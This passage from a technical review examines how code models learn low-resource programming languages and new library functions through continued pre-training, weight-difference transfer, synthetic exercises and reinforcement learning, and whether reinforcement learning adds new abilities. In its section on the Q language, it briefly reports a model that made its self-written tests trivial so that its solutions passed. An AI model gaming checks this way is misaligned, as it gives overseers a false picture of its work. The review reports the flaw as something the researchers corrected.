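Fine-tuning also taught the language. It raised the Gleam score on HumanEval from 6.49 to 24.74 per cent, and fewer than 20 per cent of the remaining failures were syntax errors. The MoonBit result is more striking, because 2,444 functions were enough to raise the score from 11.04 to 34.74 per cent. Pairs of descriptions and functions are effectively instruction data, so a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which tuning adds no knowledge, cannot be right. These results don't rule out a weaker version, because the gain came from data containing Gleam, which ordinary instruction data lack.

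MoonBit took less data than Gleam to reach higher scores. This may be partly because MoonBit's function headers look much like those of Rust, which has about a million repositories. A model trained on Rust would then have fewer new rules to learn.

Putting the Gleam manual in the prompt more than doubled the scores on the easier benchmarks but left McEval-Hard below 2 per cent. If the model had lacked only the rules of Gleam, the manual should have brought it close to its usual standard. Having a rule in the prompt does not seem to be enough for the model to apply it reliably through a long function. In the task-complexity framework, a program that carries only a manual therefore falls far short for this model, and a better one would probably have to include many worked examples or trained weights.

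### Weight-difference transfer

The model with continued pre-training had learned Gleam but was still a base model. Ordinary instruction tuning would be expensive, and developers rarely publish the data for it. Continuing to pre-train the instruct model instead tends to damage its ability to follow instructions. Giagnorio and colleagues avoided these problems with weight-difference transfer, a technique from earlier work on language models.

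The technique starts from the base and instruct models that the developer has released. Subtracting each weight of the base model from the matching weight of the instruct model gives an instruction difference, which records everything post-training changed. The researchers separately train a copy of the base model on Gleam, then add the instruction difference to that copy:

θ_new = θ_Gleam + (θ_instruct − θ_base).

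Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after training on Gleam. The instruction difference is 0.03, and adding it to 0.46 gives a weight of 0.49 in the new model. The same calculation applies to all 32 billion weights, involves no further training and can run on ordinary processors. It works only if all the models have the same architecture and the instruct and Gleam-trained models come from the same base.

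Nothing guarantees that the result will work, since each set of changes was made without regard to the other. In practice it worked well. This table shows the scores before and after the researchers added the instruction difference:

| Model and language | HumanEval | MBPP | McEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Gleam | 32.99 → 56.23 | 47.35 → 53.83 | 12.47 → 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, MoonBit | 41.62 → 50.71 | 44.76 → 53.04 | 25.86 → 32.60 |
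| Qwen3-8B, Gleam | 18.57 → 51.88 | 23.63 → 50.48 | 4.36 → 22.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, MoonBit | 36.82 → 44.42 | 42.08 → 45.27 | 19.87 → 19.82 |

The instruction difference carries virtually no knowledge of Gleam. Alibaba made the instruct model before Gleam was widely used, and that model solves only 0.40 per cent of McEval-Hard in the language. Yet adding the difference to the further-trained model raised its HumanEval score by 23 points and doubled its McEval-Hard score. Post-training therefore contributed something useful for a language it had barely covered.

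### What each stage contributed

Adding the instruction difference to the original base model simply gives back the released instruct model. The study therefore includes all four combinations of language training and instruction tuning. These are the Gleam scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B:

| Benchmark and training | Without instruction difference | With instruction difference |
|---|---|---|
| McEval-Hard, no Gleam training | 0.00 | 0.40 |
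| McEval-Hard, Gleam training | 12.47 | 26.08 |
| MBPP, no Gleam training | 3.46 | 9.83 |
| MBPP, Gleam training | 47.35 | 53.83 |

On McEval-Hard, the instruction difference raises the score of a model not trained on Gleam by 0.4 points, and that of a model trained on Gleam by 13.6 points. Training on Gleam adds 12.5 points without the instruction difference and 25.7 with it. If the separate gains had simply added up, the combined model would have scored about 13 per cent, half its actual score. Training on the language is therefore necessary, and instruction tuning roughly doubles the score of a model that has had it.

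On MBPP, by contrast, the instruction difference adds about six points whether or not the model has learned Gleam, and language training adds about 44 with or without the instruction difference. Many MBPP problems take only a line or two, so a model that knows the language has little else to get wrong. The constant six points may come from something unrelated to Gleam, such as reading the request better or ending the answer more cleanly.

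HumanEval shows the largest gain for the 32-billion-parameter model but is the least reliable of the three benchmarks. The Python scores of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B suggest its tuning data may have resembled HumanEval. Translating the problems into Gleam would not remove that advantage, because a model trained on a problem in Python can still reuse the algorithm. McEval-Hard is better evidence because its problems are newer and harder.

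These results fit the intermediate view well, but they do not show whether post-training taught the model to apply its knowledge or brought out a skill it already had. The base model may have been able to plan hard programs all along, and post-training may only have made it do so consistently. Giagnorio and colleagues sampled ten programs for each problem but did not report how many problems each model solved within several attempts. If the Gleam-trained base model solved most of the same problems within many attempts, the effect of the instruction difference would look more like elicitation. Another check would be to transfer a difference from tuning on code-free general conversation. If that worked equally well, programming practice could not be the cause.

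The syntax errors complicate the division of labour. In the 32-billion-weight model, adding the instruction difference cut syntax errors from 752 to 571 in Gleam and from 645 to 171 in MoonBit. The difference cannot have supplied MoonBit's grammar, so the model must already have learned much of the grammar it had been getting wrong. Some of the errors may instead have come from stray text around a correct function, which a compiler would also reject.

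By contrast, Qwen3-8B's syntax errors in MoonBit rose from 545 to 1,863, and its score on hard problems did not improve, although its instruct version also reasons before it answers. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that, because a small model has limited capacity, better understanding of the tasks came at the expense of some accuracy in syntax. A simpler possibility is that the two sets of weight changes partly conflicted.

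### Languages with a little data

Pre-training data includes some code in most of the languages that programmers struggle to get help with. The Stack, a public collection of code used to train the StarCoder models, has 64 gigabytes of Python, about one gigabyte of OCaml and half a gigabyte of Scheme and Racket. A model may know more about languages like OCaml and Racket than it can reliably use, so better tuning data might bring out some of this knowledge.

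Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, first tried two simpler methods. They trained a small StarCoder model for three more passes over existing Lua, OCaml and Racket code, which was inefficient and sometimes made the model worse. They also had the larger, 15-billion-weight StarCoderBase write its own Racket exercises, but most of the resulting programs were faulty. Some called helper functions that did not exist, and one confused a digit with the number the computer uses to store it.

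Their solution, MultiPL-T, relies on the model being much better at Python. They began with 22 million Python functions from The Stack and kept those that had a description, passed a type checker and used only the standard library. A StarCoder model wrote tests for these functions, and the researchers kept the 133,168 functions whose tests ran at least 90 per cent of the lines. StarCoderBase then translated the functions into the target language, while an ordinary program translated the tests. The researchers ran each translated function against its tests and discarded those that failed. This gave them tens of thousands of working functions in each of Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket.

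Models tuned on these functions did better than other tuned versions of the same base models. StarCoderBase wrote all the translations itself, so the knowledge it gained from training on them did not come from a stronger model. The algorithms came from the Python originals, and only translations that passed the tests were kept. MultiPL-T is similar to SelfCodeAlign in this respect, and its success suggests that the model had learned more Racket and OCaml in pre-training than its usual answers showed. The data also improved the 34- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Code Llama, which are better at programming than StarCoderBase.

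The method needs a model that gets at least some translations right. Giagnorio and colleagues left it out of their Gleam study because the models could not translate into a language they had not learned. In *CodeRise*, Wen, Chen and colleagues describe the same cold-start problem for languages with extremely little data, and start instead from the language's full formal syntax. One would expect this limit if filtering brings out existing knowledge, because a filter can find and strengthen what a model learned in pre-training, but someone has to supply the rules of a language it did not learn.

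The benefit of tuning also depends on the size of the model. An earlier study, *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025), tuned instruct models on about 38,000 R functions and 40,000 Racket functions made with MultiPL-T. Before tuning, DeepSeek-Coder-1B solved 61.3 per cent of HumanEval problems in Python but only 14.3 per cent in R and 7.0 in Racket. Tuning improved it substantially, while examples in the prompt did not help. The 33-billion-weight version started at about 31 per cent in R and 33 in Racket. It got worse at both languages after tuning and better with examples in the prompt.

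The researchers suspect that 40,000 functions are too few to improve such a large model. The functions may also have been worse than what the large model could already write, since a model half its size produced them. But this cannot be the full explanation, because similar data helped the large Code Llama models. Either way, a large model that improves with a few examples in its prompt must already have learned a good deal about R and Racket.

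For a small model, training on the target language can matter more than size. *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* reports that models specialised in Pharo, a language descended from Smalltalk, completed Pharo code more accurately than both their base versions and much larger code models.

### The Q language, stage by stage

Banks use Q, a very terse language, to query large databases of market prices. In *Technical Report: Full-Stack Fine-Tuning for the Q Programming Language*, Hogan, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 instruct models on Q through continued pre-training, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has 542 training and 136 test problems, all programming puzzles from the website LeetCode.

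Before any of this training, the models could read Q far better than they could write it. These are some of their first-attempt scores:

| Model | Write Q from a description | Translate Q into Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.6 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 75.0 |

A model that translates three quarters of Q programs into working Python has some understanding of them, although the test programs closely follow Python's structure and use readable words such as `count` and `while`. To write Q, the model must produce the exact names and symbols, whose meanings it can often guess from context when reading. A model can therefore score low on writing Q and still know some of the language.

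Help in the prompt improved the results of strong models much more than those of weak ones. With four attempts, Claude Opus 4 solved 39.7 per cent of the problems. When the researchers added a short Q reference, sample programs and feedback on failed attempts, it solved 66.9 per cent. The same help raised Qwen2.5-32B only from 6.6 to 11.8 per cent and did not improve GPT-4.1's score. The Gleam manual's failure to help one mid-sized model may therefore be weak evidence about what a stronger model could do with a manual.

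Hogan and colleagues had no Q solutions to train on, so they had Qwen2.5-32B write them. They gave the model a Python solution to each puzzle and up to eight attempts to translate it. They ran the attempts in a Q interpreter and, after every 20 new successes, tuned the model on all the successful solutions so far. In an early version, the model wrote its tests together with its solutions, and it passed many puzzles by making the tests trivial. Once they fixed this, training on the model's own successful solutions stalled after several rounds. Progress resumed, with a jump in newly solved problems, only after they continued the model's pre-training on Q code from GitHub and the official documentation.

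The effect of each stage is clearest for the 7-billion-weight model. Before training, it solved none of the 136 test problems at the first attempt. Continued pre-training on about 1.5 million tokens raised that to between four and nine problems (3 to 7 per cent), depending on the settings. Supervised tuning on the LeetCode solutions then raised it to 37.5 per cent. But when the researchers skipped continued pre-training and tuned the original instruct model, it reached 46.3 per cent.

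This reverses the ranking from the Gleam study, where continued pre-training beat fine-tuning. The content of the data probably explains the reversal. The Q files from GitHub contain mostly database tools and queries, while the tuning examples were puzzles of the same kind as the test, solved in the same Python-like style. The difference of about 12 problems is also uncertain, because changing only the length of tuning moved the score between 34 and 46 per cent. Still, the experiment suggests that knowledge of a language isn't tied to a particular training stage. The model learned the Q it needed for the test from the data that contained it, which happened to be requests with answers.

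Reinforcement learning further improved every model except the smallest, which has 1.5 billion weights. The final 32-billion-weight model solved 59 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4. Morgan Stanley's *qqWen 72B RL* reports that a later model with 72 billion weights was accurate enough after continued pre-training to go straight to reinforcement learning without supervised tuning.

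One reason for skipping supervised tuning was the style of code it taught. Hogan and colleagues found, from informal use, that their models often gave better answers to everyday Q questions before tuning than after. The tuning examples had taught the models to write Q like Python, which suits the benchmark but not the database queries that people mostly use the language for.

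## Library functions released after pre-training

A code model has much less to learn for a new library function than for a new language. It can already write Python and can usually plan the program. The only missing information is the function's name, parameters and behavior. For example, version 3.0 of pandas, a library for working with tables, added a function called `col`, which lets programmers select the long trips in a table by writing `trips.loc[pd.col("duration") > 1800]`. A model trained before that release cannot work out that `col` exists.

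A model pre-trained before a library function was released is missing only a few facts about it, so researchers can put those facts in the prompt, in the tuning data or in neither, and compare the results.

### Finding functions a model does not know

In *NOVELAPIBENCH*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a separate set of tests for each model. They compared releases of 21 Python libraries from before and after December 2023, and listed the functions, classes and methods (all called functions here) that were new or had different parameters. This gave 2,600 candidates. For each one, they collected its name and parameters, a few usage examples, an explanation of how it works, and its source code.

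GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then wrote programs with a gap that the new function should fill. The model under test sees the surrounding code and a description of what the missing lines should do, but not the function's name. It tries each task three times without documentation, and the task stays in the set only if all three attempts fail. The task must also be one that GPT-5-mini can solve with the documentation, which removes most faulty tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, this left 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions.

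A solution passes if the program runs without error and calls the new function the same way a reference solution does. This rule makes scores without documentation very low. In one task, the model must mark the trips in a ride-sharing log that belong to riders whose trips average more than 30 minutes, using "a deferred expression", which means `pandas.col`. A program that makes the same comparison in the older way fails even if it produces the right table. In one group of 348 tasks, the model without documentation wrote its own replacement for the function 272 times. A score near zero therefore shows that the model does not know the function, which is why the tasks were chosen, but it is little evidence of how well the model programs.

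Supplying different parts of the documentation shows which facts the model needs:

| Information in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name | 20.4% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

An explanation of about 300 words was almost useless by itself, while two or three examples did nearly as well as the full documentation. This comparison favoured the examples, because GPT-5-mini had used the same ones to write the tasks. With fresh examples, the score on a slightly smaller set of tasks fell from 67.8 to 61.0 per cent, still well above the 44.5 per cent for names and parameters. Adding the parameter list to the examples raised success on existing functions that had changed from 61.2 to 71.4 per cent, but made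 almost no difference for new functions.

With all the documentation, the model solved 86.0 per cent of the easy tasks but only 44.4 per cent of the hard ones, which place the function in a longer program. Having the documentation is therefore not enough, and tuning might help the model use it.

### Tuning on other functions

To find out, Liu and colleagues tuned the model with LoRA on about 1,500 tasks covering 722 functions and tested it on 348 tasks covering 178 other functions. In ordinary supervised tuning, the training prompts contained no documentation. In a variant, most prompts included the right documentation mixed with that of two unrelated functions.

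| Model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| Supervised tuning | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| Tuning with documentation in most prompts | 1.7% | 85.3% |

Tuning improved the model's use of facts in the prompt, but the model still needed them. The training data did not contain the 178 test functions, so the model had no opportunity to learn their names. The result therefore does not show that tuning cannot store facts.

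Supervised tuning fixed 57 of the model's 100 failures with documentation and caused 17 new ones. In 23 of the 57, the untuned model had called the wrong function or written its own replacement. Tuning may have fixed these only by teaching the model to call the function in the prompt, since every training example used a library function. Another 16 of the 57 were mistakes in the surrounding program, which look more like a lack of skill.

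The untuned model could already solve many of the tasks that tuning seemed to add. Its first-attempt score with documentation was almost the same on the full set of 1,670 tasks as on the 348, and within five attempts it solved 86.0 per cent of the full set. The tuned model's first-attempt score was lower, at 82.8 per cent. By the test described earlier, tuning seems more likely to have made the model more reliable than to have given it a new ability.

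### Tuning on the functions themselves

In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether tuning can store the facts, using 296 functions that each had an easy, a medium and a hard task. They trained the model on two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, without documentation. They also trained a control model on the same number of tasks about other functions from the same libraries.

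With the usual training schedule, the two models scored 1.9 and 1.5 per cent. When the researchers made ten passes through the data instead of three and used a learning rate five times as high, the model trained on the target functions solved 19.5 per cent of the new tasks, while the control solved 1.9 per cent. Tuning can therefore store facts about a function, even from two examples.

The tuned model stored the library functions in a form that was hard to reuse. It solved 97.4 per cent of its training tasks but failed four out of five new tasks that used the same functions. The untuned model solved 65.6 per cent when it had the documentation.

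More examples of each function help, up to a point. *CODESYNC* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) studied 220 functions whose parameters had changed in six popular libraries, including NumPy and PyTorch. The researchers found 15 real uses of each function on GitHub and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite every call for the old and the new version. They used ten for training and five for testing. They compared five methods on five models with about 7 or 8 billion weights: supervised tuning of all the weights, supervised tuning with LoRA, and three kinds of preference tuning that treated the outdated call as the worse answer.

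All five methods made the models' calls more like the correct ones. When completing a call, the untrained models scored between 6 and 8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of textual overlap, and the trained ones scored between 12 and 32. In a separate test on 32 functions, five examples of each function gave relatively poor results, ten gave better results, and 20 or 50 were little better than ten.

BLEU is a poor measure of whether a model knows a function. One wrong parameter name can make a call fail while changing only a small part of its text, and a valid call can differ from the reference. Wang and colleagues did not run the completed calls, but they did ask the models to pick the valid call from four options, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 28.5 to 33.7 per cent with the best method. DeepSeek-Coder fell from 31 to below 8 per cent because it stopped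 answering in the required format. The models had learned to write calls that resembled the new version, but most had become only slightly better at telling a valid call from an invalid one.

### Memorising a signature and using it

A function's signature is its name and parameter list. Next-token training on signatures can teach a model to recite them without teaching it to use them. For example, training on the line `sub(pattern, repl, string)` makes `string` more probable after `sub(pattern, repl,`. It has much less effect on the probability that the model will answer `string` when asked "What is the third parameter of `sub`?", or call `sub` when a user asks for a URL slug. These are different contexts, and training adjusts the probabilities in the contexts it contains.

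Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026, *In-Cell Learning*) took 67 functions and classes from cyclopts, a Python library for building command-line programs. The version they used was newer than their models' training data. At first they trained on three listings of each signature. The training loss fell to 0.33, so the model had largely memorised the listings. But when they asked a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to name the parameter at a given position in a signature, it was right only 2.7 per cent of the time.

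They then added prose that restated the order of the parameters in other ways, such as a numbered list and sentences like "takes a first, then b". This prose contained no new facts and did not use the wording of the test questions. The same model now answered 31 per cent correctly, and versions with 1.7 and 8 billion weights answered 35 and 31 per cent.

Whether the models could use these facts in code is less clear. The researchers asked them to complete a call so that it set only one specified parameter, but the models almost always failed, even on Python's standard modules, which they already knew. In an easier test, the models ranked the correct parameter name against wrong ones at the right place in a call. The 4-billion-weight model put the correct name first 37.9 per cent of the time, up from 14.3 per cent before training, while guessing would have scored 10.6 per cent. The model could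 therefore use some of the knowledge in code, though choosing a name from a list is far easier than writing a working program.

The training method was also unusual in moving each weight only within the rounding error of a compressed copy of the model, so ordinary fine-tuning might store more. In another experiment with the method, training on seven Python libraries improved scores on the ranking test by about 11 points each, while training on an eighth, `requests`, added only 2.7. Yet `requests` had the second-largest drop in training loss of the eight. A falling training loss shows that a model is getting better at predicting its training text, but it is not evidence that the model has gained knowledge it can use.

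### Exercises for a private library

This gap matters to companies because much of their code depends on private libraries that no public model has seen. The usual remedy is to find the relevant documentation and put it in the prompt. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when the search finds exactly the right documentation. Its stand-ins for private libraries were ndonnx, which handles arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which is used to program graphics processors. Both first came out in 2024. The test has 169 tasks for one library and 187 for the other, and a typical task needs five to seven library functions.

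For each task, they gave the models the specifications of exactly the functions it required. This helped less than one might expect. On numba-cuda, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 35.9 to 44.2 per cent and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 from 30.0 to 39.0. In one failure, the specification of `multiply` stated that at least one input had to be an ndonnx array, and the prompt also described the function that makes such arrays. The model passed in an ordinary array anyway. (The scores without documentation are well above zero because some tasks can be solved without the library.)

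Their alternative, PriCoder, turns the documentation into exercises. The model that will be trained receives the specifications of one to five functions and writes a task with a solution. Functions that few exercises have covered so far are more likely to come up. The model then merges two or three earlier exercises into a new one that needs more functions together. Each exercise must parse, pass tests that the model writes, and satisfy a language model that judges whether the task is realistic and the solution fits it. Zhang and colleagues made 20,000 exercises for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda and tuned each model on its own with LoRA. The training prompts contained no documentation. These are the first-attempt scores:

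| Model and library | Untrained | Untrained, specifications in prompt | Trained | Trained, specifications in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, ndonnx | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ndonnx | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ndonnx | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, numba-cuda | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, numba-cuda | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
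| Llama-3.1-8B, numba-cuda | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

In five of the six cases, a trained model without documentation did better than an untrained model with the right specifications. The untrained model had an advantage because the specifications also identified which functions to use, while the trained models had to recall both the functions and when to use them.

The models' errors confirm that they had stored facts. On ndonnx, an average of 26 per cent of the untrained models' library calls were to functions that did not exist, compared with 4 per cent for the trained models. The share of required functions that appeared in the solutions rose from 21 to 62 per cent.

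As in SelfCodeAlign, each model wrote its own training examples, but here it did so with the documentation in front of it. The new facts came from the documentation. The model supplied the Python and the ideas for tasks, and the tests removed many of its mistakes. The design of the exercises mattered a great deal, as these scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show:

| Exercises used for training | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
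|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 16.0 |
| Written directly, without merging or filtering | 33.0 | 17.9 |
| Merged but not filtered | 43.9 | 28.5 |
| Filtered but not merged | 44.9 | 32.6 |
| Merged and filtered | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write 200 ndonnx exercises directly, 74 per cent used fewer than four library functions and 46 per cent had obvious errors when run. A model trained on exercises like these gets little practice in combining functions and learns some calls incorrectly.

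Tuning on a library's own material has worked less well. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected the documentation, source code and examples of 11 recent software frameworks, large libraries that a whole project is built around. Tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on this material raised its score on multiple-choice questions from 19.6 to 29.7 per cent, but its score on writing functions for real projects fell from 7.5 to 6.5 per cent.

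This looks like another case of knowledge that a model can recall but not use, though the questions and the programming tasks cover different frameworks, and the model may have learned more about some than others. With only 131 functions to write, a one-point change could also come from just one or two of them. It is more certain that the tuned model still failed at nearly all the programming.

The material contained what a stronger system needed to solve more of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 6.1 per cent of the programming tasks from the task descriptions alone, and 34.2 per cent when it worked through Claude Code, which let it search the frameworks' files, run its programs and correct them.

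### Following documentation that contradicts memory

A changed function poses an extra difficulty because the model remembers the old version and may use it even if the prompt describes the new one. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to correct this. They took changes from the release notes of data science libraries and had GPT-4 write equivalent code for the old and new versions. Human experts then checked the code, which gave about 2,000 examples. In training, the model receives the old code and a note about the change, and has to write the new code.

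Instead of running the program, Wu and colleagues rewarded its similarity to the expected code. If s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, a program with valid syntax earns

reward = 3.5s − 1.5,

and one with invalid syntax earns −2. A separate reward of 1 or −1 depends on whether the answer has the required layout. Partial credit turned out to be important. When only an exact match earned the full reward, the model hardly improved or even got slightly worse. A likely reason is that in many groups no program matched exactly, which left nothing to learn from.

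CodeUpdateArena is a set of programming problems built around invented changes to 54 functions. No model could have seen these changes in pre-training, and the prompt always described them. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 67.3 per cent of the problems at the first attempt before further training, and 78.7 per cent after the better of two versions of reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 75.7 per cent without further training. Supervised tuning raised the 7B model only to 69.4 per cent. DeepSeek-Coder-7B solved 59.1 per cent before further training, 53.4 per cent after supervised tuning, and 63.6 per cent after reinforcement learning instead.

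Training taught the models to act on a description of a change, though it could not have given them the invented facts. This skill carried over from converting old code to writing new programs. Supervised tuning on the conversion examples carried over much less well.

### How far this supports the intermediate view

Under the intermediate view, tuning should help a model use documentation for functions it has never seen, and NovelAPIBench and ReCode both support this prediction. But both experiments started from instruct models, so they show what extra, specialised training adds and do not compare a base model with its instruct version.

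The two experiments also give different evidence on whether training created a new ability. In the NovelAPIBench experiment, the untuned model could match the tuned one if it had five attempts. In ReCode, the Qwen model without the extra training solved only 74.0 per cent of the problems within five attempts, fewer than the trained model solved with one. Five attempts are too few to settle the question, but the ReCode result is harder to explain as training bringing out an ability the model already had.

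The other part of the view, that facts come mostly from pre-training, needs qualifying because tuning can also add facts if its data state each one in many ways or use it in many programs. Tuning with PriCoder taught models new facts about hundreds of functions, well enough for them to write working programs from memory. As with the Q language, learning the facts depends on whether the training data contain them.

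It is also unclear how general the skill of applying facts is. In the NovelAPIBench experiment it seemed general. With documentation in the prompt, the model trained on the target functions scored 74.6 per cent and the one trained on other functions scored 73.1, a difference small enough to be chance. In the PriCoder experiment, practice with a library added 4 to 17 points even when the prompt contained the specifications. Some of that gain may come from habits specific to the library, such as converting arrays before multiplying them. Zhang and colleagues did not test a model trained on one library with the specifications of the other, which would have shown how much of the skill carries over.

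## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on test results can teach a code model anything it did not already know. The model trains only on a set of problems, its own programs and the results of running them, so it is hard to see where new knowledge would come from. But related methods have taught programs that started with random moves to beat the best human players at Go.

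### Learning only from what the model writes

Reinforcement learning rewards only programs that the model itself writes, so it can't directly reinforce a good program that the model never writes. The model can still improve gradually, because rewarding one program makes similar ones more likely, and one of those may contain a better idea. But if the reward is all-or-nothing, the model must first write a program that succeeds.

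If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, a group of 16 programs contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This probability is 56 per cent when p is 5 per cent, 15 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and 0.16 per cent when p is 0.01 per cent. Groups without a success teach the model nothing, so training concentrates on problems the model can already solve sometimes.

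Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, that pre-training limits exploration. A Go player chooses among a few hundred moves, but there are so many possible programs that blind search would never find a working one. Pre-training makes sensible programs likely, but it also keeps the model close to what it already tends to write. Samples that differ greatly from its usual output are mostly nonsense, and reinforcement learning makes them even rarer.

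### More reliable on fewer problems

Training of this kind can raise a model's score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model can solve 80 out of 100 problems, each with a 5 per cent chance per attempt. After reinforcement learning it can solve only 60, but each with a 60 per cent chance. These are the expected percentages of problems solved:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Tuned model |
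|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| 10 | 32.1 | 60.0 |
| 28 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 79.5 | 60.0 |

The tuned model is nine times as good at the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 28 attempts, which researchers call a crossover. This means that the tuned model has lost the ability to solve some problems, and that these outnumber the ones it has gained. The 60 problems it solves could still include several that the base model would never solve.

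### The case that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and questions about images, taking up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. The researchers concluded that current methods make a model find its existing solutions more often but do not add new ones.

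Their most detailed results concern mathematics. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
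| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised the score at the first attempt by three points but lowered the score at 256 attempts (pass@256) by more than four. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on the new problems between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent.

For code, Yue and colleagues tested two public models. CodeR1-Zero is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on 12,000 programming problems, and DeepCoder-14B started from a model already tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The curves on LiveCodeBench followed the same pattern as in mathematics, as did CodeR1-Zero's curves on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On a subset of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, CodeR1-Zero solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model solved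 one that its starting model had not and missed four that it had.

Those numbers are too small to show a real loss, but they show that little was new. Both code models also started from tuned models, because reinforcement learning for code tends to be unstable on raw base models. The results are therefore evidence about what reinforcement learning adds to earlier post-training, and only weak evidence about post-training as a whole.

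Supervised tuning on a stronger model's reasoning gave a different result. A 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this only in mathematics, but the Nemotron model showed a similar result for code, where its lead on Olympiad problems grew with more attempts. A stronger model's solutions can contain approaches that the student would never have tried. Self-distillation without a teacher doesn't supply such approaches, so one would expect it to share the limits of reinforcement learning.

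### How solid the crossovers are

A crossover on a graph can occur by chance. The estimates for 100 and 101 attempts come from the same samples, so if chance results on a few problems push one curve below the other, it will stay there for a long stretch. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) therefore counted a crossover as real only if the trained model was reliably ahead at some number of attempts and reliably behind at a larger one, with a 95 per cent margin of error that covered the whole curve at once.

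Yang first applied this test to nine public models on 1,000 mathematics problems, with the answer lengths that earlier studies had allowed. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models as evidence. The curves for all four crossed visibly, but only one of the nine models met the standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. This gives the optimists less support than it may seem to, because with 1,000 problems and 256 samples each, the test would have detected a drop as small as the one estimated for ProRL, one of the nine, only about a fifth of the time.

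Whether a crossover appeared depended heavily on the limit on answer length, because a short limit hid what the base model could do. At 8,000 tokens, one 1.5-billion-weight base model hit the limit in 30.6 per cent of its answers, compared with 12.2 per cent for DeepScaleR, the same model after reinforcement learning. DeepScaleR showed no crossover at that limit, an uncertain one at 16,000 tokens and a clear one at 32,000.

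With the 32,000-token limit, 1,060 new competition problems and 128 samples per problem, two small models had real crossovers and two larger ones did not:

| Model | Change at 1 attempt | Change at 128 attempts | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL, 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason, 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

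ProRL's developers trained it for an unusually long time and presented it as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, so its crossover is a notable result for the sceptics. The losses are small, however. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems (3.1 per cent) that the base model had solved at least once, and without those problems neither model has a crossover.

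In most attempts at the "locked" problems, the trained models repeated the same wrong answer. Two problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, show how unpredictable this is. The base model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and the other not at all. Yang argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever answer is already most common, so it can reinforce a wrong answer as easily as a correct one.

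Yang also compared training methods, starting from one small mathematics model and allowing up to 4,096 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, though only one of these crossovers met the strict standard. A version tuned on written solutions to 1,405 problems stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended up solving 24 more. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' contrast between reinforcement learning and learning from supplied solutions.

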